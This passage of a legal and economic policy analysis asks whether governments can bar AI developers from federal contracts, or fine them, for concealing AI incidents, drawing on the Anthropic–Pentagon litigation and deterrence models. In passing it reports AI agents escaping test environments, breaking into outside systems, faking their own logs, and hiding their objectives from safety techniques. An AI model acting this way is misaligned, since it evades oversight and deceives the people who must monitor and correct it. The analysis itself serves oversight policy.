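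The government can usually respond more freely to a contractor's speech than to an ordinary citizen's, because it has to manage its own operations. Lin found that this leeway did not apply because officials had gone far beyond ending a contract, banning Anthropic across the government and telling military contractors to stop doing business with it. She added that the government would have lost even with that leeway.

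A developer excluded for hiding an incident could make the same argument. If it had criticized the administration, and agencies had ignored similar omissions by its rivals, a judge might conclude that the missing report was only an excuse. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial reason for a penalty, officials have to prove they would have imposed it anyway. They could do this more easily if they had published the rule before the dispute and applied it to every developer.

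Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process. That ruling matters whatever an agency's motives are. A company has a right to be considered for a federal contract, though not to receive one. Officials must normally give it notice and a chance to respond before they damage its reputation and take away that right. In March, Lin had called Trump's order "a permanent debarment with absolutely no pre- or post-deprivation process," according to Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received one of the two documents setting out the Pentagon's decision only on March 19, more than two weeks after the exclusion took effect.

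An agency can sometimes act first, but it has to show a specific, urgent need. An AI agent's ongoing attack on government computers would probably meet that test, but a six-month delay in reporting probably would not.

For this part of the ruling, Lin relied on an August D.C. Circuit decision about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company." Hesai won on procedure, but the court left the listing in place while the Pentagon reconsidered. A developer could likewise prove that it had not received a fair hearing and still be excluded for months.

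The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. An agency that wanted cloud companies to cut off a developer for hiding an incident would also lack statutory authority. It could set terms for the work it paid for, but it would need new legislation to control the rest of a contractor's business.

### Why the appeals court upheld the exclusion

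In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's separate decision under section 4713. The main question was whether a supplier must have bad intentions to count as a supply-chain risk. The statute covers anyone who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" technology the government uses. Anthropic argued that Congress was worried about hostile states and other bad actors.

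Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), they read "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skillfully. They focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." On this reading, a company that openly restricts how the Pentagon can use its product may be a risk. The majority also found no constitutional violation and deferred considerably to the Pentagon on national security.

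Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the statute was aimed at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means," and pointed out that the majority's reading could cover any contractor that enforced restrictions the Pentagon considered unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism.

The two courts answered slightly different questions, because section 3252, unlike section 4713, refers to an adversary. But they disagree about whether the Pentagon treated Anthropic constitutionally and how far to trust its judgment.

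Neither court considered a developer that had hidden an incident. Under the majority's reading, an agency could argue that concealing a dangerous flaw leaves government systems open to manipulation, whatever the developer's motive. But the statute concerns risks to technology the government uses. The argument would be plausible if the flaw also affected the model the agency uses, and much weaker if it affected only an unreleased research model.

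Under Henderson's reading, concealment would count as deception but probably would not show intent to subvert, because a developer that hides an embarrassing test failure is trying to protect its reputation rather than sabotage the government.

Anthropic argues in its pending petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse predicts a rehearing partly because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

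Congress may also narrow the Pentagon's power. A defense bill under consideration in July would prohibit designating a US company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). That would protect a developer that openly refused a reporting clause, although an agency could still decline to hire it. The bill might not protect a developer that accepted the clause and then hid an incident.

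For now, the appeals court's ruling gives agencies a possible but risky way to exclude a developer for failing to report. Ordinary debarment is slower but has much firmer legal support.

### What could Congress require?

Congress could write a reporting duty into law and make federal contracts, grants or compute depend on compliance. The Supreme Court's main test for funding conditions comes from *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told the Transportation Department to withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court upheld the law, but said Congress must state such conditions clearly enough for states to know what they are agreeing to. The conditions must also relate to the purpose of the funding.

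The Court has also applied the clear-notice rule to private recipients. A developer could therefore object if its contract required it to report "serious AI incidents" and it later lost eligibility for not reporting an event that the contract did not clearly cover.

*Dole* also mentioned a limit on coercion, which the Court enforced in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress had threatened to take away all Medicaid funding from any state that did not expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. A state could have lost more than 10 percent of its budget, and the Court held that this left it no real choice.

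That limit exists because states have their own constitutional authority, which Congress can't take over by making them dependent on federal money. A company has no such authority, so a developer couldn't rely on *Sebelius*. Even if it could, an eligibility penalty would be hard to call coercive because the developer would have little revenue at stake, which also makes the penalty weak. South Dakota risked less than half of 1 percent of its budget in *Dole*, and Anthropic's expected public-sector revenue was about 0.7 percent of its total by the third quarter of 2026.

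A developer would have a better argument if the condition controlled the developer's speech outside the funded work. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a statutory requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court did so because the requirement made the groups profess a belief as their own, even in work the government did not fund. Congress could decide what its money paid for, but it could not use that money to control the groups' speech outside the funded work.

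A duty to report incidents in unreleased models would also reach beyond what the government was buying. But the developer would have to describe an event to an agency, not endorse an official opinion. Congress could also justify the duty by pointing out that developers often build several models with similar methods, so an incident in a research model could reveal a weakness in the product the agency uses.

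*Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006) supports a broader condition. An entire university could lose federal funding if its law school did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court unanimously upheld this rule, reasoning that Congress could have required that access directly. If Congress can require every large AI developer to report incidents, as the two pending bills would, it can probably also make reporting a condition of federal contracts.

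### How far can a condition reach inside a company?

Grove City College, a private college in Pennsylvania, accepted no direct federal aid, but some of its students paid their tuition with federal grants. It refused to sign a promise to obey Title IX, although nobody had found that it discriminated against women. In *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the students' grants brought the college under Title IX. The Court also held that the government could cut off the grants over the unsigned promise without violating the First Amendment, because the college was free to refuse the money.

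But the Court also held that Title IX covered only the college's financial aid program. Congress responded by passing the Civil Rights Restoration Act over President Reagan's veto in 1988. Since then, federal money for one part of a college has generally brought the whole college under Title IX and similar laws. Grove City College eventually left the federal student aid programs altogether.

Congress treated private companies differently. The 1988 law covers an entire company if the aid goes to the company as a whole, or if its main business is in a field such as education, health care or housing. Otherwise it covers only the plant or separate facility that receives the aid. If Congress copied that rule, a grant to run one data center might create a duty to report incidents only at that site, and the developer could test its most dangerous models elsewhere without reporting incidents there.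 An effective statute would have to explicitly cover the whole company, including affiliates that train or test models.

### Can the government compel a report?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, but less strictly for factual business information. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising if they were reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome. Lower courts have disagreed about how far that rule applies outside advertising.

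A confidential report to a regulator is easier to defend than a public statement. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The judges stressed that the agency was the only audience for the report. An AI reporting law modeled closely on the Clery Act would be harder to defend, because that act requires colleges to publish their figures.

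The wording of the questions matters too. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California blocked a state requirement that social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found that the law probably forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A developer could make a similar objection if the government asked whether its model was politically biased or a threat to humanity. Its objection would be weaker if the government asked when an agent left its test environment, which systems the agent entered and how the developer stopped it.

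A developer also can't use the risk of prosecution as a reason not to report. The Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination belongs to individuals, not corporations.

### What a lawful clause would need

The government would need clear legal authority to exclude companies for not reporting incidents outside their federal contracts. A president could try to impose this rule by executive order, using the general power to make federal purchasing economical and efficient. But when President Biden ordered contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19, several appeals courts found that the order probably exceeded that power. A reporting duty that covered all of a developer's private research could face the same objection.

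Congress has passed statutes of this kind before. Under the Clean Water Act, a company convicted of certain pollution offenses can't receive federal contracts for work at the facility where the offense occurred until the EPA certifies that the problem has been corrected. This applies even if the pollution had nothing to do with a federal contract. An AI statute could also make a developer ineligible after a court or agency found that the developer had knowingly hidden an incident.

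The definition would have to be precise enough for a developer's staff to apply when an incident occurs. SB 53's test of "materially increased catastrophic risk" would be a poor basis for exclusion, because reasonable people can disagree about whether an event meets it. A clearer trigger would be an AI agent entering an outside organization's computers without permission. The clause should set a deadline and penalize only a knowing failure to report, as the FAR's 2008 disclosure rule does. Otherwise, a developer could lose eligibility over an honest mistake about an unfamiliar event.

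Before excluding a developer, the agency should send it the evidence and give it time to reply, such as the thirty days in the debarment rules. If they disagreed about important facts, such as when the developer learned of an escape, the developer should be able to present witnesses and question the agency's. Someone outside the contract negotiations should make the decision, since Michael's two roles helped Anthropic argue that the Pentagon's security finding was a pretext. In an emergency, the agency could suspend the developer first and hold the hearing soon afterward.

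The clause would also need to explain how a developer could regain eligibility. The agency could require the missing report, access to the relevant logs and an independent check for other unreported incidents. Once the developer had met those terms, continuing to exclude it would be hard to justify as protection for the government and would begin to look like punishment.

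## What would make an exclusion outweigh the gain from silence?

A developer has a financial reason to report an incident only if hiding it would cost more, on average, than reporting it. The threat of losing three years of federal sales probably doesn't give a large AI developer that reason, because those sales are a small part of its business and the government may never discover the incident. Better detection, combined with more lenient treatment of companies that report, could make reporting the less expensive choice without a longer exclusion. A fine set as a share of revenue could also be large enough, if officials actually imposed it.

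### The condition for reporting

The economist Gary Becker (1974) assumed in *Crime and Punishment* that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. How well a penalty deters people therefore depends on both its size and their chance of receiving it.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) extends this reasoning to people who can turn themselves in. In its model, someone who has caused harm can admit it and accept a guaranteed penalty, or keep quiet and risk a larger one. People report only if the guaranteed penalty is no more than the larger penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The model also covers accidents, such as a factory's unintended discharge of a pollutant, so it fits AI incidents reasonably well.

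For an AI developer, the calculation has five parts:

- B is the gain from silence, meaning every cost the developer avoids by not reporting.
- p is the detection probability.
- F is the fine for hiding the incident.
- q is the chance that the government excludes the developer once it finds out.
- L is what the exclusion would cost the developer.

A developer that gets caught pays F and has a chance q of also losing L, so it loses F + qL on average. But it gets caught only with probability p. Reporting is therefore the cheaper choice if

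p(F + qL) > B.

B can be large. It includes the reputational damage that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) mentions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that companies bury the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and says there is evidence of this in cyber insurance. Companies may also fear exposing trade secrets, a concern that *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) links to under-reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention.

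A developer may also worry that officials will restrict its product, as they did with Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026.

### A worked example

Suppose that hiding an incident saves a developer $200 million and that the government has a 20 percent chance of finding out. If it does, the developer faces a $1 million fine, California's maximum, and certain exclusion. All of these numbers except the fine are illustrative.

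If a developer that stays silent has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the total penalty must exceed $1 billion to outweigh a $200 million gain. The fine accounts for $1 million of that, so the exclusion must cost the developer more than $999 million. The fine hardly matters to a company as large as Anthropic, which took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

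Suppose the developer sells $500 million a year to federal agencies and keeps 40 percent of that as profit. Losing those sales for three years, the usual maximum for a debarment, would cost it $600 million in profit. The expected cost of silence would be 0.2 × ($1 million + $600 million), or about $120 million, which is $80 million less than the gain from silence.

The 40 percent margin may be too high. Nolan reported that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15 percent in the third quarter, and at that rate the three-year loss would be $225 million. But that margin is what remains after research and other costs that a developer would still have to pay without its federal customers, so each lost sale would probably reduce profit by more than 15 percent of its price. The developer might, however, be able to resell the computing power those customers had used.

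Exclusion is also far from certain. If the developer thinks officials are only 50% likely to go through with it, the expected cost of silence falls to about $60 million. The exclusion would then have to cost almost $2 billion to make reporting worthwhile.

Lost private sales could make up the difference. Suppose exclusion also costs the developer $1 billion a year in sales to defense contractors and other companies that want to protect their own federal work. At the same margin, that adds $1.2 billion in lost profit over three years.

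| Sales lost for three years | Chance of exclusion | Cost of exclusion | Expected cost of silence | More than $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 100% | $600 million | $120.2 million | No |
| Federal | 50% | $600 million | $60.2 million | No |
| Federal and contractor | 100% | $1.8 billion | $360.2 million | Yes |
| Federal and contractor | 50% | $1.8 billion | $180.2 million | No, but close |

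With the contractor business included, the threat of exclusion outweighs the gain from silence if exclusion is certain, but falls just short if the chance is 50%. The government doesn't fully control the size of the loss in either case, because private customers decide whether to leave.

### Why a single detection probability is misleading

A developer usually knows whether anyone outside the company noticed an incident. Kaplow and Shavell argue that some people stay silent even when penalties are high because they know from their own circumstances that they are unlikely to be caught.

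Suppose an agent breaks into another company's systems, as in the Hugging Face case, and the developer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that someone will trace the attack. Even if tracing it would lead to exclusion only half the time, at a cost of $600 million, the expected cost of silence is about $241 million, so the developer should report.

If the agent never leaves the developer's own network, the chance of discovery might be 2 percent. The total penalty would then have to exceed $10 billion, or 50 years of profit from the federal sales in the example, and no realistic exclusion could cost that much. The threat of exclusion therefore works best for incidents the government would probably hear about anyway.

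A developer may also fail to recognize an incident. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior. The company also warned that it could lose sight of its own operations as it relied more on those models for research and coding. A penalty for silence gives a company a reason to look for such incidents only if the law also penalizes it for failing to look carefully.

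### Making exclusion more costly

The simplest way to increase L is to exclude a developer from every agency instead of ending one contract. Ordinary debarment, which the example uses, already does this. If the developer lost only one contract worth $100 million a year, the three-year loss would be $120 million and the expected cost of silence would be at most about $24 million.

The government could also use flow-down terms to reach sales made through contractors and cloud companies. Holland & Knight (2026) expected GSA's AI clause to apply across its governmentwide contracts, so one change to such a clause could affect purchases by many agencies. But flow-down is difficult when the company selling a model did not make it. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir objected that GSA's draft would hold it responsible for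 models it did not control. Nvidia objected that a publisher of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might have no relationship with the government and no way to meet its terms.

An incident clause could avoid part of this problem by having developers agree to report incidents and requiring resellers only to check that a model came from a developer on the government's list. Publishers of open-weight models might still decline to sign, in which case agencies would lose access to their models or have to make an exception. Without new legislation, the rule could cover only contractors' federal work.

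Losing a federal site or its electricity could cost a developer much more. If a data center on federal land earned the developer $2 billion a year in profit, six months without power would cost it $1 billion, just enough to make reporting worthwhile in the original example. But officials might hesitate to shut down a service that many businesses used. A ban on expanding the site would be easier to impose, though it would cost the developer less. Neither threat would work today on a developer that has no federal site.

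### Making exclusion more believable

Officials are more likely to impose a small penalty than a large one. The June draft of GSA's clause had intermediate steps of this kind, such as suspending a product and demanding a fix, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

But milder steps also cost the developer less. Suppose an agency that discovers a hidden incident has a 90 percent chance of stopping new orders for six months, which would cost the developer $100 million. That adds $90 million to the average penalty, while an even chance of the full $600 million exclusion adds $300 million. The agency could raise the average penalty further by combining the two, with an automatic hold on new orders followed by possible exclusion. If the exclusion cost a further $500 million and remained an even chance, the two steps together would add $340 million, only $40 million more than exclusion alone.

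Agencies also need to set their conditions early. In *One Bad NOFO?*, a study of how federal agencies govern the use of AI through grants, Bateyko and Levy (2025) note that agencies can recover money from recipients who depart from a grant's stated goals but rarely do so, and can rarely add new rules once funding begins. A developer would have good reason to doubt a threat of exclusion that did not appear in its contract or in a published rule.

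### Making reports less costly

The government can also reduce B by treating companies better when they report promptly. Under Kaplow and Shavell's model, the discount for confessing should be larger when the chance of getting caught is lower. If a developer caught hiding an incident would owe $601 million in penalties, and the chance of getting caught is 20 percent, the penalty for a developer that comes forward should be no more than about $120 million.

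But the developer in the example loses $200 million by reporting. If all of that comes from bad publicity and lost customers, the government can't remove it by waiving a penalty. If half comes from official reactions, such as investigations and restrictions on sales, complete leniency would reduce B to $100 million. Reporting would then be worthwhile if silence were certain to lead to exclusion, but not if the chance were only 50%.

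European aviation combines a duty to report with lenient treatment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes EU rules that require reports of certain safety events and invite voluntary ones. The rules also remove identifying details and follow a "just culture" approach, which avoids punishing people for honest mistakes. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) recommends a similar combination for India's telecom companies, which would have to report high-risk incidents but could be protected from liability for reports made in good faith.

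Too much leniency could make developers careless about preventing incidents. Kaplow and Shavell avoid this in their model by making a person who confesses pay the same amount, on average, as one who stays silent. An AI law could apply leniency only to official penalties and leave victims free to sue. But a company afraid of creating evidence of negligence would still have a reason to keep quiet. Lawmakers could bar victims from using the report itself as evidence while letting them prove their case in other ways.

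The government can also make reports useful to the companies that file them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that officials analyze trends across anonymized reports and publish advice on good practice. It says reporting should be "the path of least resistance, not a reputational risk."

### Making discovery more likely

Audits increase p, and they work even if a developer believes it has nothing to report. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, when harmful acts vary in seriousness, the authority should most often audit people who report nothing and least often audit those who report the most serious harm, because someone who has already admitted to the worst offense has nothing more serious to hide.

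Regulators can do the opposite, as Hughes and colleagues found in federal investigations of colleges. An AI regulator could instead reserve most of its audits for large developers that had reported no incidents, or only minor ones, over the past year. Some would be honest companies with nothing to report, and auditing them would impose costs on them without finding anything.

An auditor needs records to examine. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) says that an earlier draft of the GSA clause would have required contractors to preserve evidence for 90 days after a security incident. A similar rule for AI incidents would have to apply before an incident is reported, because otherwise a developer could delete the logs and never report it. Even preserved logs may not be enough, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of theirs.

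Outside researchers can also help. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for third parties who test models, arguing that they can reveal more than developers disclose. These researchers may find problems in models they can use, but they can't easily discover an incident involving an unreleased one.

Employees can expose hidden incidents, but a whistleblower's reward depends on the government collecting money, and an exclusion brings in none. Under a scheme that paid 15 percent of the penalty, an employee who exposed a hidden incident would receive $150,000 from a $1 million fine. A well-paid engineer might not risk a career for that. A reward scheme therefore needs either large fines or its own budget. It also needs staff to screen tips. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that AI agents could write convincing false reports, which attackers could use to distract regulators.

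The next table starts from a 50% chance of a $600 million exclusion and changes one or two terms at a time. All values are assumed.

| Change | Expected cost of silence | Gain from silence | Is reporting cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60.2 million | $200 million | No |
| Exclusion becomes certain | $120.2 million | $200 million | No |
| Audits double detection to 40% | $120.4 million | $200 million | No |
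| Exclusion also costs contractor sales | $180.2 million | $200 million | No |
| Leniency halves the gain from silence | $60.2 million | $100 million | No |
| Audits and leniency together | $120.4 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Audits and lost contractor sales together | $360.4 million | $200 million | Yes |

None of the four changes is enough by itself, but audits and leniency together are, even if private customers stay with the developer.

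In this formula, doubling the detection probability has almost the same effect as doubling the chance of exclusion. In practice, doubling the detection probability may have a greater effect. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to a change in the chance of punishment than to a change in its severity, although he found no prominent theory that explained why. Yung's finding that universities reported more during audits, whether or not fines followed, is consistent with this view.

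### Objections to exclusion

The most immediate objection is that agencies would lose tools they rely on. An agency could limit the disruption by blocking new orders first and giving its staff time to switch, as the Pentagon did when it began replacing Claude. Supporters can also argue that if the threat of exclusion works, agencies never have to carry it out. Kaplow and Shavell make this point about prison, which is expensive for society but need not be used if the threat of it leads every offender to confess. But developers must believe the threat, and they have less reason to believe it when an agency plainly needs their product.

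Exclusion would also give business to the developer's rivals, some of which may be hiding incidents of their own. This would give rivals a reason to accuse the developer, even falsely. But rivals can detect real problems, as Amazon did with Anthropic's Fable model. The government could accept their tips as long as it checked the evidence itself and applied the same rule to whichever company took over the contract.

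A more serious concern is that officials would use the rule to punish critics, as the district court found they had punished Anthropic. A published rule and an independent decision-maker would reduce the danger but wouldn't remove it.

Political misuse would also weaken the incentive to report. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 10 percent chance of exclusion even if it reports honestly, because officials dislike it and would use the report as an excuse. With $600 million at stake, reporting would cost it another $60 million on average, raising B from $200 million to $260 million. The threat of exclusion deters concealment to the extent that officials treat a company that hides an incident worse than one that reports it.

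Some developers might stop selling to the government, or avoid the agency that imposed the clause. According to Will, companies warned that they might have to seek federal business outside GSA if it kept its proposed terms, and Palantir urged the agency to withdraw the rule. The companies objected mainly to other parts of the clause, such as its requirements on bias, so their comments don't show how they would react to a narrow duty to report incidents. A developer that earns $200 million a year in profit from federal sales would leave only if it expected the duty to cost more than that, while one that sells to agencies at a token price would lose little by leaving. Congress could keep developers from avoiding the duty by switching agencies if it applied the same condition to every agency.

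Developers might also define incidents as narrowly as they could, though a rule based on observable events would leave less room for this. Kaplow and Shavell's model adds a penalty for passing off a serious act as a minor one, so that a company can't protect itself by filing a misleading report. The agency could also let developers report doubtful cases without conceding that the rule required it. Some events would still be hard to classify, and the agency might have to accept some unnecessary reports to avoid missing important ones.

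### Fines set as a share of turnover

A fine based on worldwide turnover grows with the developer, unlike the loss of a fixed-value contract. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be about $2.04 billion. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected cost of silence would be $408 million, twice the gain in the example. Even if regulators had only a 50 percent chance of imposing the full fine after detection, the expected cost would be $204 million, just enough to offset the gain.

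Kaplow and Shavell's analysis of prison also provides a strong argument for fines. They assume that a fine costs society nothing because it only transfers money, while prison uses up resources. Society should therefore raise fines as far as it can before turning to prison. Exclusion resembles prison because agencies and the companies that build on the developer's models bear part of the cost. By this reasoning, lawmakers should raise a $1 million fine long before they consider excluding a major supplier.

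Large fines would also pay for whistleblower rewards. An employee entitled to 15 percent of a $2.04 billion fine would receive $306 million, although lawmakers would probably cap the reward below that amount.

The year used to calculate a fine matters when a company is growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nolan, or $5.6 billion a year at that rate. A 3 percent fine on that annual figure would be $168 million, with an expected value of only about $34 million at a 20 percent chance of detection. A law could avoid this by basing the fine on revenue from the most recent 12 months.

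Fines based on turnover also do little to make companies report incidents that nobody outside can see. At a 2 percent chance of detection, a fine would have to reach about 15 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue to outweigh a $200 million gain. Regulators tend to settle for less than the maximum, and a developer would have much more reason to fight a $2 billion fine than a $1 million one.

### Control over release

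A regulator that has to approve each new model could withhold approval until the developer had reported its incidents. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval system based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model above a certain size. The regulator and the developer would agree on safety requirements and experiments to test them, and the developer could release the model only after it passed.

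Supporters argue that a regulator would have few companies to check, because few can afford to train the largest models. The developer would also have to show that its model was safe, so the government would depend less on discovering problems by chance. Because the regulator would monitor training, it might learn about some incidents before the developer decided whether to report them.

The threat of delaying a new model would also be much stronger than the threat of exclusion. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter. If a delay cost it a tenth of that revenue, it would lose about $7.4 million a day in profit, at the same 40 percent margin. An 81-day delay would cost it as much profit as losing $500 million in annual federal sales for three years. The regulator could also impose the delay on a developer with no federal business.

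But control over release can also make silence more attractive. If a developer expects an honest report to delay its model by 30 days while officials investigate, B rises by about $222 million. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the delay for hiding an incident would then have to be about 285 days to outweigh B. A regulator could reduce this incentive by promising to review reported incidents quickly and reserving long delays for concealment.

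*Certified Safe* acknowledges that developers could evade the system by using a model without approval, for example inside the company. It would also be hard to specify what counts as safe, design reliable tests and avoid slowing American innovation. The analyst David Linthicum told *Fortune* (2026) that sudden restrictions like the June export order could also push foreign customers toward models made in their own countries.

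### The case for contract conditions

Supporters of contract conditions can reply that agencies already have the power to set many of them. Bateyko and Levy call grant conditions a "hidden lever" for governing AI. In one program they describe, the Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for security cameras in public housing. The grant rules did not forbid facial recognition, and some housing officials used it with the cameras to monitor residents and build cases for eviction. The department responded by banning automated surveillance in future grants, without a new law.

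Agencies have rarely used this power. Bateyko and Levy searched more than 40,000 grant notices from 2009 to 2024 and found only nine programs with review criteria or conditions specific to AI. Agencies could do much more, at least for incidents connected with the work they are paying for. CSET similarly argues for using purchasing rules to obtain incident reports.

Contract conditions could also work on smaller developers that the state fines don't reach. Suppose exclusion would cost a company a $5 million annual contract for three years, at the same 40 percent margin. The company would lose $6 million in profit, so with a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected cost of silence would be $1.2 million. That might well exceed the gain from hiding a modest incident.

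For the largest developers, a federal contract may be more useful as a way to get auditors inside the company than as something to take away. If audits raised the chance of discovering an internal incident from 2 to 10 percent, a three-year loss of federal sales would still be too weak a penalty, even if it were certain to follow discovery, because its expected cost would be about $60 million. A fine of 3 percent of turnover would have an expected cost of $204 million, just above the gain from silence. A developer could refuse the audits, but it would then give up its federal sales every year, even if it never had an incident to hide.
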